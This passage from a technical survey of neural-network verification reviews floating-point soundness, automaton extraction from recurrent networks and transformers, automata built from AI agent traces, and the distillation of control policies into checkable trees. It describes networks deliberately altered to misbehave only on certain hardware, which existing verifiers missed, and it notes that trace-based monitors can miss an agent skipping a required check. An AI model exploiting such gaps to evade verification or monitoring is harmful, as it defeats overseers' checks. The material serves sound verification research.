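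*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the running copy might produce. Careful verifiers round lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that the range always contains the exact answer, but that isn't enough for practical soundness. In the example, a verifier that adds the small numbers first never needs to round and reports a range from 101 to 101. This range contains the exact answer but excludes the 100 that another machine would return.

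If the running copy always adds numbers in one known order and at one known precision, a verifier can follow the same steps and its bounds will hold. But graphics processors often add numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs. Szász and colleagues prove that bounds computed in one order can miss results from another, and that simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first don't always produce the lowest possible result. They suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard in general.

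To test existing verifiers, they altered a digit classifier so that it behaved normally on some computing setups and gave wrong answers on others. One pair of altered networks responded to numerical precision, and three others responded to the order of addition. A practically sound verifier should have refused to certify any of them. The researchers tried eight verifiers, some in several configurations:

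| Verifiers | Precision | Order, easiest test | Order, middle test | Order, hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | Missed | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | Missed | Detected | Missed | Missed |

All eight verifiers missed the problem in the precision test and the hardest order test. Four caught it in the middle test, but that may have been luck, since the theory gives those tools no guarantee either.

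These failures show that a verifier's proof about an exact network may not apply to the copy in use, even if the proof is correct. In the experiment, the same altered network could classify 98.11% of test images correctly on one setup and 0.11% on another. In some cases, the only difference between setups was processing ten images at a time instead of one. The hardest order test is less realistic, because none of the eight setups that the researchers tried triggered the wrong answers.

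Someone had to tamper with these networks, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary networks give different answers on different machines. Szász and colleagues cite earlier work in which reordering the operations was enough to create inputs that fool a network. Inputs with two nearly tied scores are presumably most at risk.

Teuber and colleagues write that the available equivalence verifiers, which compare two networks, also lack a principled argument for soundness under rounding, and that they therefore left quantised networks out of their own tests. They mention a separate tool, QEBVerif, designed for quantised networks.

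Engineers often split a large model's calculations across many processors, which changes how the additions are grouped. A proof that the split and original versions implement the same formula would rule out many programming errors, but it would not show that their rounded outputs are the same.

If we could bound the effect of rounding, the margin rule would cover it too, because we can add the two gaps together. Suppose a compressed copy is within 0.03 of the checked network in exact arithmetic, and rounding can shift the copy's output by at most 0.001, whatever the order of operations. A margin of 0.031 is then enough. Proving the 0.001 bound for every order the machine might use is the hard part.

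Szász and colleagues suggest that practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions about the computing setup, such as a fixed order of operations. They also point to fixed-point arithmetic, which uses a set number of digits after the point and makes it possible to bound the rounding error. In the February 2026 slides *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, Szász describes two new verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that account for changes in the order of operations. According to the slides, they can bound the behaviour that the earlier tools missed, and a paper about them was in preparation.

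## Can a finite automaton be extracted from a neural network?

A *finite automaton* is a machine with a finite list of states. Standard algorithms can check its behaviour on sequences of every length, whereas an unrolled network covers only a fixed number of steps. The main difficulty is showing that the automaton behaves as the network does.

A *deterministic finite automaton* reads a word (a finite sequence of symbols) one symbol at a time. It has a start state, a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. It accepts a word if it finishes in an accepting state. The automaton below accepts the words of 0s and 1s that contain two consecutive 1s.

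| State | What the automaton has read so far | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | No 11, and the last symbol was not 1 | A | B | No |
| B | No 11, and the last symbol was 1 | A | C | No |
| C | 11 somewhere | C | C | Yes |

Two words can share a state if, whatever is added to the end of both, the automaton should accept both results or reject both. For instance, 0 and 10 both need two more 1s in a row to be accepted. But 0 and 1 need different states, because adding a 1 gives 01, which the automaton should reject, and 11, which it should accept. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, sets out the underlying theorem, due to Myhill and Nerode. If this rule sorts all words into finitely many groups, the smallest automaton has one state per group, but if there are infinitely many groups,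 no finite automaton exists. Balanced brackets give infinitely many groups, because n opening brackets need exactly n closing ones, so each n requires its own state.

A recurrent network that accepts or rejects words works much like a finite automaton, with its state vector as the state. But the vector can take an enormous number of values, so extracting an automaton requires sorting them into a manageable number of groups.

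### Dividing the state space into cells

*Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) describes an early method that divides the range of each number in the state vector into q equal intervals. This splits the space of possible vectors into cells, which become the automaton's states. Starting from the network's initial vector, the method feeds in each symbol, records which cell the new vector falls into, and continues from there until it finds no new cells. A single sampled vector determines where each cell's transitions lead.

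If two vectors in one cell behave differently, the automaton is wrong, and the method cannot detect the error. The analyst must choose q in advance, and Omlin and Giles reported that their algorithm could extract different automata from the same network. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the length of the vector. With q = 2, a vector of 8 numbers gives 256 cells, but one of 50 numbers gives 2⁵⁰, about a thousand million million.

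There is some reason to expect the vectors to fall into natural groups. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, cite a 1996 proof by Casey that a recurrent network which robustly learns a regular language (one that some finite automaton accepts) must organise its state space to match the automaton. The proof doesn't apply to a network that has learnt the language only roughly, or has learnt something else.

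### Learning an automaton from the network's answers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used the network's answers to determine how many states the automaton should have. They built on L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* needs to be told whether the language contains a given word (a *membership query*) and whether a proposed automaton is correct (an *equivalence query*). If the automaton is incorrect, the answer must include a word that it misclassifies. If every answer is right and the language is regular, L* finds the smallest correct automaton in a polynomial number of steps.

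For the language of words containing 11, it would run like this:

1. L* gets labels for the empty word, 0 and 1. All three are outside the language, so it proposes an automaton with one state that rejects everything.
2. The equivalence query returns the counterexample 11.
3. L* now also compares words by what happens when a 1 follows them. The empty word becomes 1, which is outside the language, and 1 becomes 11, which is inside, so these two words need different states. The word 11 is itself in the language and needs a third.
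4. The remaining one-symbol extensions (0, 10, 110 and 111) each behave like one of these three words. L* proposes the automaton in the table above, and the next equivalence query finds no error.

Membership queries are easy to answer for a network, because we can just run it on the word. Equivalence queries are the problem, since there are infinitely many words to compare. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by building a second automaton from a coarse partition of the network's state space, starting with one cell that covers everything. They then explore both automata in parallel and look for two kinds of conflict:

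- The network and the L* automaton label a word differently. That word is a counterexample, and L* uses it to improve its automaton.
- Two words lead to the same cell but to different states of the L* automaton. Some ending must separate those two states, so the method adds it to both words and runs the network on the results. If the network disagrees with the L* automaton on either, that word is a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the cell is too coarse and the method splits it.

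Suppose there is still only one cell, and L* has proposed the three-state automaton. The empty word and the word 1 share the cell but lead to different states in the automaton, A and B respectively. Adding 1 to each gives the words 1 and 11, which the automaton classifies differently, so the method runs the network on both. If the network rejects 11, the automaton does not match the network. If the network accepts 11 and rejects 1, the method draws a boundary between the state vectors for the empty word and for 1.

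Each ordinary split adds only one cell, however long the state vector is. The first split is larger, cutting along the ten numbers that differ most, because otherwise the method tended to stop too early with a tiny, wrong automaton.

Every counterexample found this way is genuine, because the network itself has labelled the word. Every state of the L* automaton is also needed to account for the network's observed outputs, so a large automaton means that the network's behaviour is complicated. But as Weiss and colleagues state, agreement between the two automata does not prove that either agrees with the network. Each cell's transitions come from one sampled vector, and another vector in the cell might lead elsewhere. Unlike the merged networks described earlier, these automata are not guaranteed to allow every behaviour of the original network, so finding no fault in one does not prove that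 the network has none.

### How well the automata match

Weiss and colleagues first tested their method on the Tomita grammars, seven small languages that are standard in this field and whose automata have at most five states. They recovered the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds.

They next generated nine random languages over three symbols, each defined by a ten-state automaton, and trained a network on each. The extracted automata agreed with their networks on about 99.9% of random words, even at a length of 1,000 symbols. Eight of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states and one had 155. Six of the nine runs hit the 30-second limit, so the method returned its latest automaton before reaching agreement with the network. On the same networks, Omlin and Giles's method did not finish within 1,000 seconds. Its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states and could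 follow almost no words of length 1,000 to the end.

These networks were favourable cases because Weiss and colleagues kept only those that had learnt their language almost perfectly. Across a wider set of 54 networks, the method converged on the correct language 36 times. It once accepted a two-state automaton for a five-state language. The automata extracted from that group of three networks matched them on about 93% of words on average, so if the other two were nearly perfect, the wrong one matched its network on only about 80%.

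Another example shows that a correct-looking automaton can mislead. The language consists of the digits 1 to 5 in order, with repeats allowed and lower-case letters scattered among them. A network scored 100% on 20,000 training words and 2,000 test words, and L* proposed the right automaton after 9.5 seconds. An analyst who stopped there would have concluded that the network had learnt the language. After another 85 seconds, the comparison found that the network accepts "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5 and so is not in the language.

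### Brackets and email addresses

Weiss and colleagues then trained a GRU and an LSTM, two common kinds of recurrent network, to recognise balanced brackets with letters mixed in. They trained each network on about 44,700 words, with brackets nested up to 11 levels deep. For comparison, they also ran L* with a simpler equivalence check that only tried random words. They limited each run to 400 seconds.

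| | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the network on its training set, using the partition | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| Agreement using random words | 87.12% | 94.19% |
| Deepest nesting the automaton handled, using the partition | 8 | 8 |
| Deepest nesting using random words | 2 | 3 |

Nearly every counterexample led L* to add one more level of nesting. This could have gone on indefinitely, because no finite automaton can handle every depth. In the GRU, however, the search found an unbalanced word that the network accepts, and the next automaton no longer matched balanced brackets to any fixed depth. The random search found no such word. The network had learned quirks of its training data that a perfect training score did not reveal.

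An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, but within seconds the method found that it also accepts strings with no @ sign, such as "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net". Random search found nothing in 400 seconds beyond the example supplied at the start.

The automaton extracted from this network was useless as a surrogate. L* proposed a 134-state automaton after 178 seconds, but its accuracy on the training set was close to random guessing, and the run timed out before producing a better one. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learnt. But the misclassified addresses are real mistakes, as anyone can confirm by running the network on them. A failed extraction can therefore still find faults, although it can't rule out others.

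### Why no general method can settle equivalence

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every network in one broad class, whether the network and its surrogate ever disagree. The networks are ReLU language models, which assign each word a weight by multiplying the probabilities of its symbols and the probability of stopping at the end. The surrogate is a *probabilistic automaton*, which has a probability for each transition and for stopping in each state.

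Their proof starts from the halting problem. No algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that an equivalence test would be such an algorithm:

1. Take an automaton with one state and one symbol, a. At each step it produces an a with probability ½ or stops with probability ½, so a word of n a's has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.
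2. Given any program and input, build a recurrent network that simulates the program as it reads a's. Earlier work by Siegelmann and others shows how to do this, storing the program's memory in the digits of the network's hidden values. One neuron, h, stays at 0 until the program halts and then becomes 1.
3. Let the network's score for a be h and its score for stopping be 0. Convert the scores to probabilities with powers of 2, so that the probability of a is 2ʰ/(2ʰ + 1). This is ½ while h is 0, and ⅔ when h is 1.
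4. The network matches the automaton on every word exactly when the program never halts.

The distance between two models cannot be computed exactly either. It is zero only if the models are equivalent, so computing it would also solve the halting problem. Marzouk and de la Higuera also prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a finite automaton accepts any of the words to which a network gives a weight above a given threshold. A verifier would want to know this if the automaton describes forbidden words.

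Some restricted questions do have answers:

- If we consider only words up to a fixed length, there are finitely many to compare. The problem is EXP-hard, however, which means that the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.
- If the probabilities in each model add up to 1 over all words, an algorithm can decide whether the models differ by more than c on any single word. It lists words until those listed account for at least 1 − c of the probability in both models. Each remaining word then has a probability of at most c in either model, so the difference can't exceed c.
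- Adding a length limit to the question about c leaves it NP-hard, even for networks that store each number in two bits.

The threshold c is a weak guide to how similar two language models are. If two models each spread their probability evenly over a million texts, with no text in common, the probabilities they assign to any single text would still differ by at most one in a million.

The undecidability proof needs hidden values with unlimited precision, which real computers don't have. A network that runs on a computer has finitely many states, so an exact automaton for it always exists. But a state vector of a hundred 32-bit numbers allows up to 2³²⁰⁰ states. The number of states also limits the W-method, a classic result in software testing. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains that this method generates a test suite of manageable size that proves a system equivalent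 to an automaton, provided that the system has no more states than the automaton. We can rarely know whether a trained network meets this condition.

Marzouk and de la Higuera left open whether equivalence is decidable when a network only accepts or rejects words, the case that Weiss and colleagues studied.

### Checking a property while the automaton is still rough

A weaker guarantee is available if a small chance of error is acceptable. In a *probably approximately correct* version of L*, which Angluin also proposed, an equivalence query succeeds once enough random words show no disagreement. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, combine this with a check of a property. An automaton describes every word that the network may accept, and the goal is to show that the network accepts no others. Each time L* proposes an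 automaton, the method checks it against the property exactly:

- If the proposed automaton accepts a forbidden word, the method replays it on the network, as in the refinement loop for merged networks. If the counterexample is spurious, L* uses it to improve the automaton.
- If the automaton accepts no forbidden word, the method samples random words to look for any that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. If it finds none, it reports that the property holds, with a stated error rate and confidence.

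Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested this on 30 networks and 138 properties, alongside random testing and a two-stage method that finishes extracting the automaton before checking it.

| Method | Properties for which it found a fault | Average time | Average length of the word that exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 |
| Extract first, then check | 30 | 444 s | 7 |
| Check during extraction | 109 | 21 s | 11 |

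Random testing found the most faults, but the words that exposed them were about ten times as long, which makes it harder to see what went wrong. Checking during extraction produced automata with 26 states on average, compared with 319 when extraction came before checking.

The automaton can also help find related faults from a single one. In one case the network wrongly accepted the word abcee, whose first four symbols formed a loop in the automaton. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop between 1 and 100 times, and the network was wrong every time. They found such repeating faults for 81 of the 109 counterexamples.

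An automaton can help find faults in a network without modelling it accurately. Seven other networks had learnt to recognise possible chains of contact between people during an epidemic, with an average test accuracy of 99%. The method found a fault in each one using an automaton with only two states, which can't have been a good model of the network.

When the method finds no fault, its guarantee covers the network itself, but only on words drawn the same way as the random samples. Khmelnitsky and colleagues drew each symbol with equal probability, which can produce very few of the words that matter. Only about one in two million random strings over the email network's 38 characters ends in ".com". An automaton that rejects everything would agree with the correct rule for email addresses on more than 99.999% of such strings.

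### Automata with probabilities

An accept-or-reject automaton discards the probabilities a language model gives to each possible next symbol, which are most of what the model computes. In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss and colleagues adapted L* to produce a probabilistic automaton. Their method treats two beginnings of a text as equivalent if the model's probabilities for what comes next differ by no more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, probabilities of 0.50 and 0.54 count as equal, and so do 0.54 and 0.58, but 0.50 and 0.58 do not. The grouping therefore depends on judgement as well as on the model. The resulting automata predicted the networks' behaviour at least as well as simpler models that look only at the last few symbols.

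Another method, in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019), checks the most promising candidate counterexamples first. If the most promising candidate is longer than any word that could have appeared in training, the method treats the automaton and the network as equivalent. This stopping rule is practical but unproven, and the search may never stop. Both methods query the network directly, so they describe the model and not just a log of its past behaviour, but only to the extent that their queries cover that behaviour.

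### Transformers

A transformer doesn't carry a state vector from one step to the next, so it is less obvious what to partition. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) solves this by building a recurrent stand-in for the transformer and then extracting an automaton from the stand-in. The paper describes the resulting state transitions as closer to a "simulation" than to a true picture of how the transformer works. The stand-in may also differ from the transformer, and the automaton may differ from the stand-in.

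Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, apply the method of Weiss and colleagues directly to the transformer, without the stand-in. They partition the values just before the transformer's final output layer and extract *Moore machines*, which are automata that give each state a label from any finite set instead of only "accept" or "reject".

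The transformers had a single layer and were trained on sequences of 32 symbols. For six simple languages, the method recovered the intended machine in 17 of 18 runs, mostly in under 0.3 seconds. The exception was a transformer that had not learnt its language well.

The seventh language, Parity, contains the words with an odd number of 1s. Parity is hard for transformers to learn, and the ones tested were right only 46% of the time near the end of sequences of length 100. The method still returned the correct Parity machine in two of three runs, but on those long sequences the extracted machines matched the transformers' predictions only about half the time. The transformers were right on shorter sequences, and the comparison apparently ended before it reached words long enough to reveal the difference. Extracting the right automaton is therefore poor evidence that the network has learnt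 the right rule.

In a different experiment, Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on valid examples, and extraction revealed a failure to learn the intended language. For the language of words containing only 1s, the extracted machine had a single state that accepted everything. It matched the transformer on every test prediction, but the transformer was wrong at every position tested.

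All of these methods describe a network's inputs and outputs. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, looked for an automaton's states inside a network. They trained a small transformer on problems such as adding a series of numbers modulo 60, like moving the minute hand of a clock, and had it write down the running total after each step. They could match 90% of the neurons in the last MLP layer to a particular total. Each of these neurons became active mainly when its total was the correct next one. This is evidence about the model's internal workings, but the task is itself a 60-state automaton. The transformer can also read its current state from the totals it has written, so it doesn't have to keep track of that state internally.

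### Automata from the records of AI agents

A large language model with a fixed context window is technically a finite-state system too, with the text in the window as its state. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of just 1,000 tokens give about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ states, so any usable automaton has to be far coarser.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built such automata for agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. They started from recorded runs and reduced each message to an activity, such as "search" or "edit". The automaton has a start state and one state for each activity, so its current state records only the most recent activity. It allows one activity to follow another if that happened in the recorded runs, but the researchers removed most transitions that occurred only once. Across 12 datasets,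 the automata had 7 to 43 states and could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in runs that weren't used to build them.

Suppose a recorded run goes user, search, edit, search, execute. "Search" follows "user" and "execute" follows "search", so the automaton also allows user, search, execute, even if no agent ever did that. In effect, it is a table of which activity can follow which. Cho and colleagues found that its predictions were almost identical to those of a bigram model, which predicts each activity from the previous one.

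Such a simple model can still be useful. Cho and colleagues combined its states with other features of each run, such as message lengths and error rates, to predict which runs would fail. On their best dataset, a failed run received a higher risk score than a successful one 94% of the time.

However, the automaton describes only the agent's recorded runs. Gold showed in 1967 that it is generally impossible to learn a system's full language from positive examples alone, and Cho and colleagues don't claim to have done so. An agent may later do something that appears in no record, so a missing transition from "read a password" to "send an email" doesn't show that the agent would never do one after the other. L* can at least test new words on the network, which a fixed set of records doesn't allow.

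The automata also miss some irregularities in the order of steps. They rejected at least 99.9% of runs with shuffled steps, but only 61% to 98% of runs with a single step deleted, depending on the dataset. A monitor that relied on this test alone could therefore overlook an agent that skipped a required check.

Cho and colleagues also built one automaton from the runs of four different language models on the same customer-service tasks, and it could follow each model's runs perfectly. They take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape an agent's behaviour more than the choice of model does. This is weak evidence on its own, because an automaton built from all four models' runs should fit each of them. Separate automata for each model shared 80 to 92% of their transitions, which adds some support. If they are right, such an automaton describes the agent's working environment more than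 the language model inside it.

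## Can a learned policy be distilled into a model that a checker can handle?

A *policy* is a rule that maps each situation to an action. For example, a network that steers a drone takes the drone's position and surroundings as input and picks a movement. Engineers usually train such networks by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out actions and a training procedure adjusts it to collect more reward. Because each action affects the situations that follow, an analyst verifying a policy has to consider many decisions in a row, together with a model of how the environment responds.

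Converting a network exactly into a decision tree is practical only for small controllers. A model distilled from the network's behaviour can be small enough for a checker to handle, but it is not guaranteed to match the network on every input.

### Training a tree on its own mistakes

The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, records the states the network visits and the actions it takes in them, then fits a tree to this data. Because the tree is trained only on states the network visits, a mistake may take it to a state it was not trained on, where it may make further mistakes.

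*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) cites a result by Ross and Bagnell on how much worse a distilled tree can perform than the network it copies. Suppose a run has T steps, each step adds a penalty of at most 1, and the tree disagrees with the network on a fraction ε of the states that the network visits. The tree's total penalty can then exceed the network's by up to T²ε. The bound grows with T² because the tree can make its first mistake at any of the T steps, and that mistake can affect every step from then on.

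Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an algorithm called VIPER that addresses the problem in rounds:

1. Run the network, and record the states it reaches and the actions it chooses.
2. Fit a decision tree to the records.
3. Let the tree choose the actions for several runs. For each state it reaches, record the action that the network would have chosen there.
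4. Add these records to the earlier ones, fit a new tree to all of them, and return to step 3.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in validation.

An earlier algorithm, DAgger, already trained the imitator on states that it reached itself. VIPER adds a weight for each state, based on the network's Q-function. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the network from then on. If V(s) is the expected reward when the network also makes the first choice, the weight is

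w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).

This is the largest loss that one wrong action in s can cause. In Pong, where a player moves a paddle to return a ball, the weight is small while the ball is far away and large when the ball is about to pass the paddle. VIPER fits each tree to a sample in which states with large weights appear more often.

Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to show why counting how often a distilled policy agrees with the original is not enough to judge it. An agent starts in the middle of the corridor. The full reward is down a turning just before the left-hand end, and the right-hand end gives slightly less. The best policy goes left and takes the turning. A policy that always goes left differs from it on that route only at the turning, but gets no reward. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the best policy at almost every step, yet gets nearly the full reward.

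The weights also keep the trees small. On the Atari version of Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. However, the weights prioritise reward over fidelity, so the tree may often differ from the network in states where a mistake loses little reward. Li and colleagues add that some of the extra training states may never arise when the network is in control, yet they still affect the tree's structure. This is a drawback if the tree is meant to describe the network, but matters little if the tree will replace it. Their method learns only from the network's runs, and scores every action by how much reward it gains or loses compared with the network's policy.

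### Proofs about Pong and a balancing pole

Bastani and colleagues attempted their most ambitious proof on a toy version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box with a paddle at the bottom. The network played perfectly in 50 test runs of 250 steps, and a 31-node tree distilled from it also played perfectly. They wanted to prove that the tree never loses, however long the game lasts. They only needed to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the box always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies from the new position. The tree and the ball's motion both follow linear rules, so a general-purpose solver, Z3, could check all 40 steps at once.

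Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix this either by adding one test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in that region or by making the paddle one unit longer. After either repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

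The counterexample was spurious, because the original network did not make the same mistake. Bastani and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the network has other counterexamples. The tree does not over-approximate the network, so the proof for the repaired tree does not show whether the network can lose.

Their other proofs cover less. For a cart that has to keep a pole upright, they used a linear approximation of the physics to prove that a three-node tree succeeds for the first ten steps. For Atari Pong, they had no model of the game's dynamics and could not prove that the tree wins. They instead calculated how far the state could change before the tree would choose a different action. This took under three seconds for each of five states. For a comparable neural network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of these states and timed out after an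 hour on the fifth. The Atari tree reads seven numbers that describe the ball and paddle, so these results don't cover the software that extracts those numbers from the screen.

### A team of drones

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, applied the idea to several networks at once. In their simulation, five drones move on a 20 × 20 grid and have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets. Each drone senses only its surroundings and can send one of 128 message codes to drones within range. The researchers processed the drones' networks in four stages:

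- **Features.** They computed 50 quantities from each drone's observations and messages, such as the distance to the nearest target. Trees that used only the raw observations agreed with the networks on 78.2% of decisions.
- **Distillation.** They fitted one tree per drone to 100,000 recorded decisions. On 20,000 others, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. As far as the paper describes it, this was plain behaviour cloning, without VIPER's rounds in which the tree takes control.
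- **Translation.** They turned each tree into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of an event in a system with random steps. Each leaf usually takes the tree's action and sometimes a random one, at a rate based on how often the leaf's action was wrong on held-out data.
- **Checking.** A model of all five drones would be too large, so they modelled two at a time and approximated the others by random behaviour estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. They then added up the collision probabilities of all ten pairs. The sum can't be lower than the probability of any collision, provided that the estimate for each pair is right.

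PRISM found that 16 of 18 properties held, including all five safety properties. The two failures concerned capturing all the targets in time and dividing up roles among the drones. The whole check took 52 minutes. To find out whether the results also held for the original networks, Farooq and Iqbal ran the networks in 10,000 simulated episodes:

| Property | Required | Trees, calculated | Networks, simulated |
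|---|---|---|---|
| Any two drones collide | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone violates the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| The drones always keep a minimum distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team captures at least one target | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The team captures all three targets in time | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| The drones coordinate a capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

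The design of the original network made a large difference. Trees distilled from two other kinds of network, whose messages were lists of continuous numbers, agreed with those networks on only about 85% of decisions and took around three hours to check.

### What the drone results support

Farooq and Iqbal report that safety properties carry over to the networks within 0.6 percentage points. Their table shows that the 0.6-point gap is for the minimum distance and the gap for collisions is 0.1 points. A 0.6-point gap for collisions would be a weak assurance, since it is twice the estimated collision risk of 0.3%. On all three safety properties, the networks did slightly better than the trees.

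The paper describes these gaps as lying within the 95% confidence intervals, but the intervals it gives are narrower than the gaps. For instance, the interval for the minimum distance is 0.29 points either side of the simulated figure, but the calculated figure is 0.6 points away. So the trees and the networks probably behave slightly differently.

For collisions, the interval is 0.09 percentage points either side of 0.2%, so the simulation alone puts the networks' collision rate at no more than about 0.3%. The simulation is better evidence about the networks than the trees are, but it covers only drones that start at random positions spread evenly over the grid. With the trees, the researchers can trace which rules lead towards a collision and repeat the calculation for other starting positions. They would still need a new simulation to check whether the new result for the trees also held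 for the networks.

One of the paper's safety margins is wrong. Seven drones form 21 pairs, and the estimated collision probability is 0.41%. Farooq and Iqbal allow for an error of 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points in total, and conclude that the probability would still be well below the 1% limit. With that error added, it would be 2.09%. The same allowance per pair for five drones, which form ten pairs, would give 1.1%, also above the limit.

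The allowance is probably far too large. It appears to come from a test in which the estimate for the whole team moved by 0.08 percentage points when the researchers halved the data on neighbouring drones. The seven-drone pairs each have a collision probability of only 0.008% to 0.042%, so an error of 0.08 percentage points per pair would be roughly two to ten times that probability. But a sensitivity test does not give an upper limit on the error, so this part of the calculation has no proved margin. Farooq and Iqbal suggest using ranges of probabilities instead of single estimates. They expect this to raise the five-drone figure to about 0.8%, but have not yet built it into their method.

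### How disagreements add up

An agreement rate of 97.9% applies to single decisions, and a run contains many. Suppose a network and its tree start in the same state and face the same random events. They remain in the same state until they first choose different actions. If a collision happens in one run but not the other, the network and tree must have disagreed earlier. The two collision probabilities can therefore differ by at most the probability that a run contains a disagreement.

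If a tree disagrees with its network 2.1% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through 200 steps without a disagreement is

0.979²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.014, or 1.4%.

A run with one drone contains 4.2 disagreements on average. A team of five would average 21 per run, and almost no run would be free of them.

The steps are unlikely to be independent, since one difficult situation can last for several steps. The *union bound* does not require independence. It adds up the probabilities for each step, which gives 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. Farooq and Iqbal derive such a guarantee for their networks, with a collision probability of at most 0.003 + 4.2. They acknowledge that this is vacuous, because no probability is greater than 1.

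The calculated 0.3% is 0.7 points below the limit of 1%. For the union bound to fit within that margin, even with a single drone, the tree could disagree on at most 0.007/200 of its decisions, or 0.0035%. The measured disagreement rate is 600 times as high.

Even if the disagreements are clustered, we can't conclude from the agreement rate alone that the networks meet the limit. In the most favourable case, the tree disagrees at every step of a few runs and never in the others. If all runs are equally long, 2.1% of them then contain disagreements, which is still three times the available margin.

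### Why the outcomes can still match

The calculated and simulated collision rates are nevertheless close, so most disagreements must be harmless. For example, a drone whose target is two squares up and two to the right can move up or right first and arrive just as soon. With 4.2 disagreements per run, the two rates can stay within 0.7 points of each other only if no more than about one disagreement in 600 turns a safe run into a collision.

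Farooq and Iqbal give some evidence that harmful disagreements are rare. Only 7% of disagreements occurred within two squares of another drone. That is still about 0.3 per drone in each run, far more than the number of collisions, so most of these must also have been harmless, or have prevented about as many collisions as they caused. In another test, they removed the random actions from the PRISM model, and the collision probability fell only from 0.3% to 0.25%, so an occasional wrong move evidently does little damage on this grid.

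Random errors are a mild test, though, because a tree repeats the same mistake every time it reaches the same state. The toy Pong tree looked flawless in testing, but Z3 still found starting positions from which it could lose. Disagreements also matter more for some goals than others. The trees captured all three targets 4.4 percentage points less often than the networks, perhaps because doing so takes many good decisions in a row.

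To prove that the disagreements are harmless, an analyst would have to find every state where the tree and the network can differ and show that both actions are safe there. But that requires analysing the network, which distillation was supposed to avoid.

### Distillation with a proved error bound

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, prove a bound that links a distilled policy to the real environment. They start with a trained network and an environment whose rules may be unknown. From the network's runs, they learn three things together:

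- an encoder, which assigns every real state to one of a finite number of abstract states
- a model of how likely each abstract state is to follow another after a given action
- a distilled policy, which chooses its action from the abstract state alone.

The distilled policy can run in the real environment, with the encoder translating each state, or inside the model, where a checker can calculate probabilities. The bound depends on the *transition loss* L. This is the average distance between the model's probabilities for the next abstract state and the real probabilities, over the situations the distilled policy encounters in the real environment.

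Suppose an analyst wants to know the probability of a crash, discounted so that a crash t steps away counts only γᵗ as much as an immediate one. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the real value and the model's value differ on average by at most

γL/(1 − γ).

This is the sum γL + γ²L + γ³L + …, so errors again add up over the steps, but later errors count for less. The researchers derive the bound from a similar one on the bisimulation distance between real states and their abstract versions.

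The proof requires three assumptions. The environment must be ergodic, meaning roughly that the long-run frequency of each state doesn't depend on where a run starts. Tasks that restart after every episode satisfy this. Rewards must lie within known limits. The encoder must never map two real states with different labels, such as "safe" and "crashed", to the same abstract state. Delgrange and colleagues ensure this by storing the labels in the abstract state.

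L isn't known exactly, but the researchers can estimate an upper limit on it by running the distilled policy. About 33,400 steps are enough to estimate that limit to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence.

In a follow-up, *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023), they improved the training method and calculated the probability of failure for five standard control tasks, with γ = 0.99. The last column below applies the 2021 bound to their results:

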